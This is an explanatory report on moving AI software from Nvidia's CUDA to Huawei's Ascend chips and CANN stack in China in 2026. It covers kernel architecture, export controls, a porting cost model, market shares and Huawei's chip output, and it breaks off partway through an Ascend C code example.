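# Moving AI software from Nvidia CUDA to Huawei Ascend in China, 2026

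## What CUDA and Ascend are, and what moving between them involves

CUDA is the American chip company Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics processors (GPUs). It consists of a programming language close to C++, a compiler, a large set of libraries and other tools, and it works only with Nvidia's GPUs. Ascend is a line of AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei, which calls them neural processing units (NPUs). Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is the Compute Architecture for Neural Networks (CANN).

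A Chinese developer with an Ascend chip cannot simply run existing AI software on it, because only the top layer of that software is independent of the chip. A model written in Python looks much the same on any chip, but it relies on many small programs that engineers wrote for Nvidia hardware, and an Ascend chip cannot run them. Someone has to supply an equivalent for each one the model uses, then check that the replacements give correct results at a reasonable speed.

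By 2026 some of this had changed. Huawei's new 950PR chip was more compatible with CUDA than the older 910C, according to unnamed people quoted in a March Reuters report, *Huawei's new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). In the autumn, Huawei and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released open-source programming tools for Ascend (Uko, *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*, 2026). AI models had also started to write low-level chip code.

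Nvidia had stopped shipping its H200 chips to China, and new US rules restricted the overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Firms with less access to Nvidia chips may move to Ascend even if porting has not become easier. The $12 billion that Huawei reportedly expected from AI chips in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, 2026) is therefore weak evidence about the software.

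### The layers between a model and a chip

The top layer is the model code, usually written in Python, which defines the model. It calls a framework, most often PyTorch, an open-source library that began at Meta. The framework breaks the model into operators, each a single mathematical step such as a matrix multiplication. Each operator needs a kernel, a low-level program that carries out the step on a particular type of chip. If a model is too large for one chip, a communication library moves data between several. Below these layers, the runtime allocates memory and launches kernels, and the driver connects the operating system to the device.

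CANN is organized the same way. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Huawei employees, describes CANN's driver, runtime and libraries as analogous to Nvidia's. *MindVL* (2025), a paper on training an image-and-text model on Ascend, matches most of the components one by one with their Nvidia counterparts.

| Layer | Nvidia | Huawei |
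|---|---|---|
| Model code | Python | Python, with changes wherever the code names CUDA |
| Framework | PyTorch, with CUDA support built in | PyTorch with the torch_npu adapter, or Huawei's own MindSpore |
| Compiler for whole models | TensorRT | Graph Engine |
| Library of ready-made operators | cuDNN | aclNN |
| Templates for new kernels | CUTLASS | Ascend C, high-level interface |
| Language for kernels | CUDA C | Ascend C, low-level interface |
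| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Runtime | CUDA runtime | Ascend runtime |
| Driver | Nvidia driver | Ascend driver |

The two stacks are less alike than the pairing makes them look. *MindVL* (September 2025) found that CANN had the core functions but was short of rarely used operators, third-party tools and community resources. PyTorch on Nvidia chips also has a compiler that can generate new kernels while a program runs. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026), a field study on 16 Ascend 910 chips, found no equivalent in the Ascend software for serving models. Kernels there come from Huawei's library or are compiled in advance, and operators or data shapes they don't cover fall back to running step by step.

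How much such gaps matter depends on whether the chips are used for training, which means computing a model's parameters, or inference, which means running the finished model for users. Training requires more of the software because the chips must also calculate how to change every parameter after each pass through the model, which takes additional kernels, and a large training run must keep many chips synchronized for weeks. A company can use different chips for each job. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Nvidia chips and used Huawei's 950PR for inference.

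The model's design also matters. Many recent large models are mixture-of-experts models, in which part of the network consists of parallel blocks called experts, and each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 have 671 billion parameters but use 37 billion for any one token because they use 8 of 256 experts at a time, according to Zuo and colleagues. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the experts usually sit on different chips, so token data has to be sent to them and back. A slow or faulty communication library can cancel out the benefit.

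### One matrix multiplication on two chips

The Python line `y = x @ w` multiplies a matrix x by a matrix w. To get each entry of y, the computer multiplies a row of x number by number with a column of w and adds up the products. If x has M rows and K columns, and w has K rows and N columns, this takes about 2 × M × K × N operations, or roughly 137 billion for two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices.

The line of code is the same for both chips. PyTorch checks which device holds the matrices and passes the operator to that device's software, which is different for each chip.

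On an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch's built-in CUDA support selects a kernel. The kernel cuts the matrices into tiles, blocks small enough to fit in the chip's fast local memory, and assigns each tile of the result to a group of threads. The threads load the matching pieces of x and w into their shared memory. The GPU's matrix units (Tensor Cores) multiply the pieces and add up the products, and the threads write the finished tile to main memory.

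On an Ascend chip, torch_npu maps the same operator to a kernel from CANN. The chip has two kinds of computing unit, the cube unit for matrix multiplication and the vector unit for element-by-element work. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, describes how data moves through the chip during matrix multiplication. A transfer engine copies tiles from main memory into small buffers that feed the cube unit. The cube unit multiplies them and collects the sums in another buffer, and the result then goes back to main memory. Whoever writes the kernel has to direct these movements explicitly. If the next operator works element by element, the data must also reach the vector unit, which has its own buffer.

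The arithmetic is identical and the steps correspond fairly well. Xue and colleagues summarize the correspondence in a five-row table, but conclude that directly translating the source is not enough, because efficient code for Ascend often needs restructuring around the chip. The hardware performs well once the code has been restructured. In their tests, a half-precision matrix multiplication reached about 324 trillion operations per second on the 910C, 85.5% of the corresponding peak.

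Matrix multiplication, however, is the easy case, because the cube unit is designed for it. Newer operators are more likely to cause trouble. *CANN Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI-written Ascend kernels, points out that each new family of models brings new variants of attention (the step in which a model relates tokens to one another) and new ways of routing tokens to experts. Engineers then have to divide and schedule the work for Ascend again.

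A kernel that works may still waste much of the chip's performance. *老黄最担心的事还是发生了？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), suggests that ordinary code might get half of a chip's performance and a highly optimised kernel 80 or 90 per cent, though these figures are illustrations, not measurements. A comparison of two chips is therefore often partly a comparison of their software.

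### Four routes from CUDA to Ascend

Developers have four ways to make the move:

- They can keep their PyTorch program and put an adapter, torch_npu, under the framework, so that operators reach Huawei's kernels in place of Nvidia's.
- They can rewrite kernels by hand in Ascend C, Huawei's C++-based language.
- They can write kernels in a language that compiles for several makes of chip, such as TileLang, an open-source language resembling Python.
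- They can translate existing CUDA code, a job they now often give to AI models that write, compile and test the new kernels themselves.

A project may need more than one of these. An adapter can only pass an operator to a kernel that exists, so a model with an unusual attention step may run mostly through torch_npu and still need a few new kernels.

Opinions differ widely on how much effort migration takes. Zuo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that CANN's adapters make porting existing workloads "almost friction-free", while Yu wrote in 2026 that migration is "far from a recompile". Huawei's interest in selling chips is a reason to discount the first statement somewhat. But Yu was serving large mixture-of-experts models, one of them with image input, which rely on the least mature parts of the software. An ordinary model built from common operators could be much easier to move.

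ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), which retells an August 2026 *South China Morning Post* article, cites one researcher's estimate that moving an established operation to Ascend adds at least 50% to a project's time and expense. A digest of the same article, Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Nvidia chips*, adds that open models such as DeepSeek's might take only an extra month, because engineers can build on the community's existing work. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 could take a large team more than six months. These estimates all come from a single article, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The gap between one month and six is more informative, because it shows that the time and expense depend heavily on how much of the work others have already done and published.

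### Why CUDA's advantage feeds itself

Nvidia has had a long time to build up such published work. McMahon's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* traces the start to 2007, when Nvidia released CUDA for scientific computing. The company faced a chicken-and-egg problem, since developers wanted hardware to test on and customers wanted software to run. Nvidia got around it with the gaming cards that people already owned. It made CUDA free but kept the source code closed, and it helped researchers move their algorithms over. In 2012, researchers used CUDA and Nvidia GPUs to train AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network. Nvidia later added libraries such as cuDNN, which spared developers much of the low-level work.

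Good libraries then attracted developers, who published code and answered one another's questions. This made CUDA the obvious choice for new engineers to learn, so companies could hire people who already knew it. AI labs have since built their training tools and internal workflows around CUDA, and ChinaTechNews compares switching to rebuilding part of a factory.

CUDA also gets more testing because it has more users. PyTorch's developers try out and tune new operators on CUDA first, McMahon writes, whereas torch_npu is kept outside PyTorch's main code. At a 2024 PyTorch meeting in Shanghai, a Huawei engineer acknowledged that, as a result, no automated tests check whether a change to PyTorch breaks support for devices maintained that way. Combinations of features also get less testing on Ascend. Yu found that the developers of Huawei's serving software had not tested some ways of splitting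 up a model that are routine on CUDA.

AI models now also learn to program from public code. *AgenticCANN* (2026), a paper on generating Ascend kernels automatically, describes such code as abundant for CUDA and extremely scarce for Ascend C. It reports that the main difficulty with CUDA is making a kernel fast, while with Ascend C it is getting the code to compile at all. CUDA's head start therefore extends, at least in part, to the AI tools that might help developers leave it. But AI-written kernels also threaten CUDA's main protection, the cost of engineers' time. *MusaCoder* (2026), a project that trains models to write kernels for Nvidia chips and those of the Chinese maker Moore Threads, argues that such models can cut the cost of moving operators between platforms and reduce vendor lock-in.

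This loop could also work for Ascend. If enough developers use it, for whatever reason, their fixes and forum posts will help later developers. There were some signs of this by June 2026, when *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported that a growing number of Chinese labs were trying out domestic chips for earlier phases of training.

### Complaints about CANN up to 2025

Developers who used Ascend earlier had little of that help. In September 2024 the *Financial Times* reported complaints from inside Huawei. OODA Loop's *Huawei's bug-ridden software hampers China's efforts to replace Nvidia in AI* excerpts the report, in which an unnamed researcher said that CANN made the chips "difficult and unstable to use" and that poor documentation made random errors very hard to trace. Asia Business Daily's *"Complaints Mount" Huawei AI Chip... Can It Become an 'NVIDIA Alternative'?*,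 drawing on the same reporting, adds that an engineer briefed on Baidu's use of the chips said they crashed frequently. Huawei sent engineers to Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent to help transfer training code from CUDA to CANN. McMahon likens this to Nvidia's work with researchers in CUDA's early years.

Users gave similar accounts. In February 2025 an intern who had spent six months working with the 910B called the experience "a road full of pitfalls" on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, according to McMahon. The intern could rarely find solutions online and sometimes needed help from Huawei's support staff. One commenter guessed that CANN would not be mature until 2027. In June 2024 another Zhihu author wrote that any public model needed deep optimisation by Huawei before it would run on the company's platform, and that the work was slow.

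Software was also holding up data centres' switch from Nvidia to Huawei, according to a report relayed by Zafar in *NVIDIA's GPU Software Makes Chinese Efforts To Switch To Domestic AI Chip*. DeepSeek reportedly gave up training a model on Ascend, partly because of CANN's limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*.

Much of this evidence is anecdotal, often anonymous, and several of the articles repeat one another, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate. But the accounts agree that errors were hard to trace, documentation was thin, and users depended on Huawei's own staff. Huawei announced in 2025 that it would make CANN open source, which would at least let outsiders read and repair the code (TechRadar, *Brave or foolhardy?*). Tom's Hardware reported that in spring 2026 developers were still saying CANN lagged well behind CUDA in usability and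 maturity, even as orders for the 950PR came in.

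## Government pressure, chip supply and the orders behind the revenue forecast

Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to unnamed people cited in the Financial Times' *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China*. They based this forecast on orders Huawei had already received, rather than on chips delivered. They also said the total could rise if Huawei increased production faster than planned, but no revised figure seems to have appeared since. Huawei did not respond to the newspaper, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story when Arámburo relayed it on 1 May 2026.

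Most of the orders were for the 950PR. *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK, reported that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 of these chips during the year. Each cost about 50,000 yuan, or 70,000 yuan for a version with faster memory. At roughly 6.8 yuan to the dollar, 750,000 chips would bring in between $5.5 billion and $7.7 billion. That is about half of the forecast or somewhat more, so the figures are reasonably consistent.

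The Financial Times reported that CANN still lagged well behind CUDA and was difficult to use, which greatly increased clients' operating costs. Reuters' sources linked the large orders to the 950PR's better compatibility with CUDA and its faster responses. Both accounts can be true, since the new chip may be easier to port to than the old one but still harder to use than Nvidia's. Neither outlet measured the work involved, and the firms placed their orders while two governments were making Nvidia chips hard to get.

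### Chinese measures against foreign chips

The Chinese measures below became known through press reports, many of which cite unnamed people. None is a published rule, so the exact wording and the penalties for ignoring them are unclear.

- 2025, reported instructions: Authorities advised companies against buying certain Nvidia chips, and reportedly barred foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money.
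- 2025, reported subsidies: Data centres that used domestic chips could get cheaper electricity.
- Spring 2026, reported instruction: The government told technology companies to support domestic producers and to limit their use of Nvidia chips to sites overseas, according to one of the Financial Times sources.
- May 2026, reported instruction: Companies with US permission to buy Nvidia's H200 backed away after receiving direction from the Chinese government, as Quartz (2026) relayed from Reuters.
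- June 2026, draft: The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres. Local suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including AI chips, according to Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, who drew on a Bloomberg report.
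- July 2026, reported pressure: Market sources told Liu (2026), in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms*, that large AI companies faced direct pressure to use more local chips.
- November 2026, reported decision: The government withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by Kok and colleagues.

An electricity subsidy makes Ascend cheaper to run but still lets a company choose foreign chips, while a bar on foreign chips removes that choice, at least in the data centres it covers. The draft plan would mostly bind the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom, which are due to run most of the network. Its 80% figure applies to core technology as a whole, so the share for chips alone could be different.

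In January 2026 the government agreed to import several hundred thousand Nvidia H200s, according to a Reuters report cited in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The later instructions may have been partly a bargaining position, and could change again. Nvidia was not counting on that. In its annual filing, the company said it was "effectively foreclosed from competing in China's data center computing market", as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported.

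### US export limits and the stalled H200

The US government has restricted exports of advanced Nvidia chips to China since 2022. Nvidia responded with weaker models for the Chinese market, most recently the H20, which made up most of its $17.1 billion of AI chip sales there in fiscal 2025. The US banned the H20 in spring 2025 and cleared it again a few months later. That year the US Commerce Department also warned companies that using Ascend chips could breach US export controls. The warning mainly concerns firms with business outside China, which are more exposed to US enforcement.

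In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which is much more capable than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Under a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, officials review licence applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists conditions such as proof of sufficient supply in the United States, independent testing there and safeguards against remote access by others. In early February the State Department was still holding up sales for a national security review, and Chinese customers were waiting to learn the terms before ordering, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (2026).

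By May the US had approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Each could buy up to 75,000, but Nvidia had reportedly delivered none, according to TrendForce. If ten companies had bought the maximum, they would have received 750,000 H200s, the same as the number of 950PR chips Huawei planned to ship.

US regulators required Chinese customers to use Nvidia's H200 chips only inside China, while Chinese authorities wanted companies to keep their Nvidia chips abroad, so buyers could not easily meet both conditions. As a result, the H200s did not clear customs, and Nvidia later stopped shipping them.

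### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies could still use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres in other countries, which also let them keep their CUDA code. Since November 2023, US rules had required a licence to export advanced chips to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, even if its data centre was outside China, and the Commerce Department repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But a non-Chinese company could buy the chips for its data centre abroad and rent them to Chinese customers.

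A new rule restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. It also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some US-owned customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release (BIS, 2026) that the rule aims to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions by computing remotely.

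Morrison Foerster and Kok et al. both give 19 November as the rule's start date. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) instead reported a 90-day delay, but the law firm's detailed account is more reliable.

A lot of computing power is at stake. Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research, whom Kok and colleagues interviewed, estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese firms. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected this overseas capacity to nearly triple during 2027, from the equivalent of about one million Nvidia H100 chips to 2.8 million.

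The effects showed within days. Tencent warned that its next generation of models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that was to serve ByteDance. All of this could well affect orders for 2027, but it cannot have influenced the orders behind the $12 billion forecast, because Huawei received those orders more than six months earlier.

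### When porting pays

A simple calculation shows how these restrictions change a company's decision. Suppose it can either buy Nvidia chips and keep its CUDA code, or buy Ascend chips and port the code. Porting pays when

F + m × T < N × T × (p − k × a)

The left side is the cost of the software work. F is the one-off cost of porting, m is the yearly cost of maintaining the Ascend version, and T is the number of years the company will use it. The right side is the saving on chips. N is the number of Nvidia chips the company would otherwise need, p is the yearly cost of each, a is the yearly cost of an Ascend chip, and k is the number of Ascend chips needed to match one Nvidia chip.

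In an invented example, a company planning for three years spends 30 million yuan on porting and 10 million a year on maintenance, so the software work costs 60 million yuan. An Nvidia chip costs 150,000 yuan a year and an Ascend chip 60,000, but the company needs two Ascend chips to replace each Nvidia chip. Each replacement therefore saves 150,000 − 2 × 60,000 = 30,000 yuan a year, or 90,000 over three years. The company breaks even if it replaces about 667 Nvidia chips (60 million ÷ 90,000).

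A company that needs 1,000 chips would save 90 million yuan on hardware, or 30 million after paying for the software work. One that needs 500 would save only 45 million on hardware and lose 15 million overall. Large companies therefore have a reason to move first, because they spread the cost of the same software work over more chips.

The table shows how the break-even point moves when one of the invented figures changes and the others stay the same.

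| Change | Break-even, in Nvidia chips replaced |
|---|---|
| None | about 667 |
| Porting costs 15 million yuan instead of 30 million | 500 |
| An Ascend chip costs 55,000 yuan a year instead of 60,000 | 500 |
| The work needs 1.6 Ascend chips per Nvidia chip instead of 2 | about 370 |
| The work needs 2.5 Ascend chips per Nvidia chip instead of 2 | none: porting never pays |

Halving the porting cost has the same effect here as cutting the yearly cost of an Ascend chip by 5,000 yuan, which an electricity subsidy might do. An increase in porting therefore doesn't by itself show that the software improved. The results in the table also depend heavily on k, which software partly determines. If poor kernels leave half of an Ascend chip's performance unused, the company needs twice as many chips.

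If the company cannot get Nvidia chips at all, their price no longer matters, and it has to compare porting with not doing the work. The formula then uses v, the yearly value of the work one Nvidia chip would have done, in place of p. If v is 200,000 yuan, again an invented figure, each replacement is worth 200,000 − 120,000 = 80,000 yuan a year. The break-even point drops to 250 chips, so the company that needs 500 should now port.

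The software is unchanged in this example, and the company is worse off than before. It gains 60 million yuan over three years with Ascend, compared with the 75 million it would have gained with Nvidia chips. That 15 million difference is the same one that made porting a bad choice earlier, but Huawei now sells 1,000 more chips. The company that needs only 200 Nvidia chips still can't justify porting, so it has to rent computing power or give up the project.

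If a company would have been willing to buy Nvidia chips, v must be at least as high as p, so losing access to those chips cannot raise the break-even point. The restrictions should therefore be expected to increase Ascend sales whether or not CANN improved.

Rough prices suggest that savings on hardware alone would not have attracted many buyers to Ascend. Epoch AI, a research group, puts Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000 and assumes about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT. The B300 has twice the memory bandwidth, so for work limited by memory speed, the two chips cost about the same for the same amount of work, before any porting costs. For work limited by arithmetic, the B300 is nearly seven times as fast on paper, which makes Ascend much more expensive for the same work. These comparisons leave out electricity and how many years each chip is used, and Chinese companies cannot freely buy the B300.

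### The main orders

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent all placed large orders for the 950PR, according to Tom's Hardware. Demand rose sharply after DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 with support for Ascend, and the chip's price reportedly rose by about 20%. In the invented example, a 20% increase in the yearly cost of an Ascend chip would raise the break-even point from 667 chips to more than 3,300 for a company that could still buy from Nvidia, but only from 250 to about 360 for one that could not. Continued heavy ordering at higher prices would be expected if many buyers had no good alternative, though V4 also gave them a new reason to want the chip.

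According to The Deep Dive's *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue*, ByteDance alone committed more than $5.6 billion to Ascend purchases in 2026, after buying almost none before. This figure is hard to reconcile with the others. At 50,000 yuan each, $5.6 billion would buy about 760,000 chips, slightly more than all the 950PRs Huawei planned to ship. Even at 70,000 yuan, it would buy more than 540,000 and leave few for Alibaba and Tencent. The sum may include complete servers or later deliveries, but it is doubtful without confirmation from another source.

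DeepSeek's own order is better documented. The company plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) and other accounts of a Bloomberg report. Some translations mistakenly give 16,000, but the figure in 华侨网's *DeepSeek被曝将采购16万颗华为昇腾950DT* (2026) is 16万, or 160,000.

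The plan depends on supply, and nobody has reported that the chips are installed. According to Outlook Business's summary of the same report, DeepSeek intends to use them to run its models and has no current plans to train on them. By Epoch AI's figures, a 950DT has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100, so the whole order would nominally equal roughly 80,000 H100s.

### Shares of the Chinese market

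*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports June 2026 forecasts by the Taipei research firm TrendForce, which divide China’s AI server market as follows.

| Maker of the chips | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign suppliers such as Nvidia and AMD | 34% | 21% |
| Chinese chip suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon | 46% | 56% |
| Chinese internet companies designing their own chips | 20% | 23% |

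Other figures differ a good deal. Hutong Research put Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market at 55% in 2025, while TrendForce gives 34% for all foreign suppliers together. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in spring 2026 that the company's share had dropped to zero. Analysts at Bernstein expected it to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% over the coming years. The sources probably count different things, such as servers, chips or new sales only, so combining their figures for different years wouldn't give a reliable trend.

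Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu claimed in the autumn that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), which cites The Register. The company acknowledged that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect, but the claim is consistent with the halt in H200 deliveries.

The shares also show that leaving Nvidia does not always mean moving to Ascend. Software has to be ported separately to Cambricon's chips and to the internet companies' own designs. Morgan Stanley expected domestic suppliers to sell about $21 billion of AI chips in China in 2026, according to the Financial Times. If Huawei reached $12 billion, it would have somewhat more than half of those sales.

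### How many chips Huawei can make

In 2026 Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand, as it admitted at its annual Connect conference in September (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Its revenue for the year therefore depends largely on production, and even a big improvement in CANN could not add many sales in the short run.

Chip production is one limit on Huawei's sales. Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which cannot buy the most advanced production equipment because of US export controls. SMIC gets substantially fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does on comparable processes. Tom's Hardware reported a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar products at TSMC. At that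 rate, a wafer started in early May would yield finished chips around the end of the year, so most of what Huawei could sell in 2026 was already in production when the forecast appeared. Two more factories dedicated to Huawei were due to open later in the year, too late to add much to 2026 supply.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor, is an even tighter limit, according to Epoch AI. Chinese manufacturers produce little of it, and Huawei has been drawing on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in. The 950PR probably avoids HBM altogether. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output separately for each type of memory:

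| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is easier to obtain |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The total is 1.5 million chips, nearly twice the estimated 800,000 in 2025. Revenue of $12 billion would average $8,000 per chip, close to the reported price of a basic 950PR.

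The estimate is uncertain, and reports on Huawei's output are easy to misread because some count dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, rather than whole chips. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. The 910C and the 950 each contain two processor dies, so that is enough for only about 800,000 chips. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei has either made far more dies than planned or used many from its stocks.

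Even 1.5 million Ascend chips would replace only part of what Nvidia could supply. Epoch AI calculates that they equal about 880,000 H100s in total processing power, less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce worldwide in the same year. Tom's Hardware rates the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, whereas Epoch AI puts the 950 generation at about half an H100. Epoch AI's figure is more useful because Epoch AI specifies which number format it compares. Epoch AI also warns that the real gap is probably wider, since CANN uses the hardware less efficiently than CUDA does.

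The shortage is worst for the 950DT, the version with the faster memory. *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian translation of the Bloomberg report, quotes a source who expected a lack of parts such as HBM to limit output to hundreds of thousands of chips in 2026. If output matches Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000, DeepSeek's order alone would take half of it. Huawei also has to supply other customers and wants to export a few chips, so DeepSeek may have to wait more than a year for the full delivery. DeepSeek has said that V4-Pro, the larger version of its model, would become much cheaper to use once Huawei's 950 systems shipped in volume.

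Smaller companies are in a weaker position. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba could rely on their earlier investments in domestic data centres, while start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax would have to rent computing power from rivals. These start-ups may then have to port their models to whatever chips those rivals were able to buy.

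## Why a CUDA kernel has to be rewritten for Ascend

Recompiling a CUDA kernel for Ascend does not work because the source code lacks most of the information an Ascend kernel needs. A CUDA kernel describes the work of a single thread and leaves much of the scheduling to the GPU. A kernel for the Ascend 910 generation has to specify when each piece of data moves, which memory it goes to and which unit processes it. Someone has to work out the missing details and add them.

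### Threads and blocks on an Nvidia GPU

A CUDA programmer writes code for one thread, and the GPU runs it in thousands of threads at once. Each thread has its own number, which it uses to find its data. Nvidia calls this style single instruction, multiple threads (SIMT).

The programmer groups the threads into blocks, often of 128 or 256. The GPU assigns each block to one of its processors, called streaming multiprocessors, and starts new blocks as earlier ones finish. The blocks normally don't depend on one another, so the same kernel can run on a small GPU or a large one.

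Threads in the same block can exchange data through shared memory, a small, fast memory inside the multiprocessor. When they load a tile into shared memory for a matrix multiplication, the programmer adds a barrier, where every thread waits for the others, so that no thread reads the tile before it is complete.

Reading from main memory takes hundreds of clock cycles. The GPU hides this delay by running threads in groups of 32, called warps, and switching to another warp whenever one has to wait. If a read takes 400 cycles and each warp has 20 cycles of work between reads, 21 warps are enough for one to always have work while the other 20 wait.

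Switching between groups of threads takes almost no time because every thread keeps its working values in registers on the chip. AMD's *Introduction to the HIP programming model* explains the same mechanism for AMD's GPUs, whose programming language closely resembles CUDA. In each cycle, the hardware can issue an instruction from any group of threads on the processor. The programmer has to supply enough threads but does not have to schedule the switches.

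The addition of two vectors, z = x + y, shows how little the programmer has to specify:

```
add(x, y, z, n):                  # each thread runs this once
    i = block_number * 256 + thread_number
    if i < n:
        z[i] = x[i] + y[i]

start 4,096 blocks of 256 threads
```

Each vector has 1,048,576 numbers, and each thread adds one pair. The kernel contains no instructions for copying data into local memory because threads can read main memory directly. It uses each number only once, so it doesn't need shared memory either. The `if` line handles vectors whose length is not a multiple of 256.

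### Separate units and memories on an Ascend chip

The Ascend 910B has 20 large cores, which Huawei calls AI Cores, and the 910C has 25 on each of its two dies, according to Xue and colleagues. Each AI Core combines one cube core with two vector cores. According to Huawei's *Basic Architecture*, the cube unit inside a cube core multiplies two 16 by 16 half-precision matrices in one step, which takes 4,096 multiplications, and the vector unit inside a vector core applies one instruction to many numbers at once.

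Each cube or vector core also has a scalar unit, which works like a very small CPU. It handles loops and branches, calculates addresses and sends instructions to the other units. It is fairly slow, so Huawei advises programmers to minimize `if` statements and similar logic.

Ascend chips have no warps to switch between, so a vector unit that runs out of data has to wait. The programmer therefore has to make sure the next data arrives in time. The vector unit can only process data in its local memory, the Unified Buffer. The cube unit reads its inputs from two buffers, L0A and L0B, and writes its output to a third, L0C. A larger buffer, L1, holds data that the cube unit reuses.

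Separate transfer engines move data between these memories:

| Engine | Main routes |
|---|---|
| MTE1 | L1 to L0A and L0B |
| MTE2 | Main memory to L1, L0A, L0B or the Unified Buffer |
| MTE3 | Unified Buffer to main memory |
| FixPipe | L0C to main memory or L1 |

Each engine and computing unit has its own queue of instructions. Instructions in one queue start in order, but different queues run at the same time. A copy and a calculation can therefore overlap, which saves time, but the hardware does not automatically check whether the calculation needs data that is still being copied.

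The cube and vector cores of the 910B and 910C have no direct path between them. According to Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 220x*, they exchange data through main memory. A 192 MB cache shared by the whole chip speeds up this exchange. Xue and colleagues give its bandwidth as 7.86 TB per second, about five times that of main memory. The original 910 had cube and vector units in the same core, so a kernel tuned for it may also need restructuring for the 910B.

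### CopyIn, Compute and CopyOut

Ascend C divides a vector kernel into three stages. CopyIn moves a tile from main memory to the Unified Buffer, Compute processes it there, and CopyOut moves the result back.

The stages pass data through queues in the program, which are separate from the hardware's instruction queues. Huawei's *Programming Paradigms of Typical Operators* compares the arrangement to a production line, where each worker does one job and passes the piece on. CopyIn takes a free buffer, fills it and puts it in an input queue. Compute takes the buffer out, does the calculation, puts the result in an output queue and releases the input buffer. CopyOut takes the result, writes it to main memory and releases the output buffer. A stage waits if a buffer it needs isn't ready.

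The addition kernel below is based on Huawei's Chinese-language sample, which processes 2,048 numbers in a single pass, but it adds a loop and a second buffer for each vector.

```
add(x, y, z):                     # each vector core runs this once
    reserve 2 buffers each for x_queue, y_queue and z_queue

    for each tile t that belongs to this core:
        # CopyIn
        a = free buffer from x_queue
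        b = free buffer from y_queue
        copy tile t of x into a, and tile t of y into b
        put a into x_queue and b into y_queue

        # Compute
        a = next buffer in x_queue        # waits for the copy
        b = next buffer in y_queue
        c = free buffer from z_queue
        c = a + b                         # adds the whole tile
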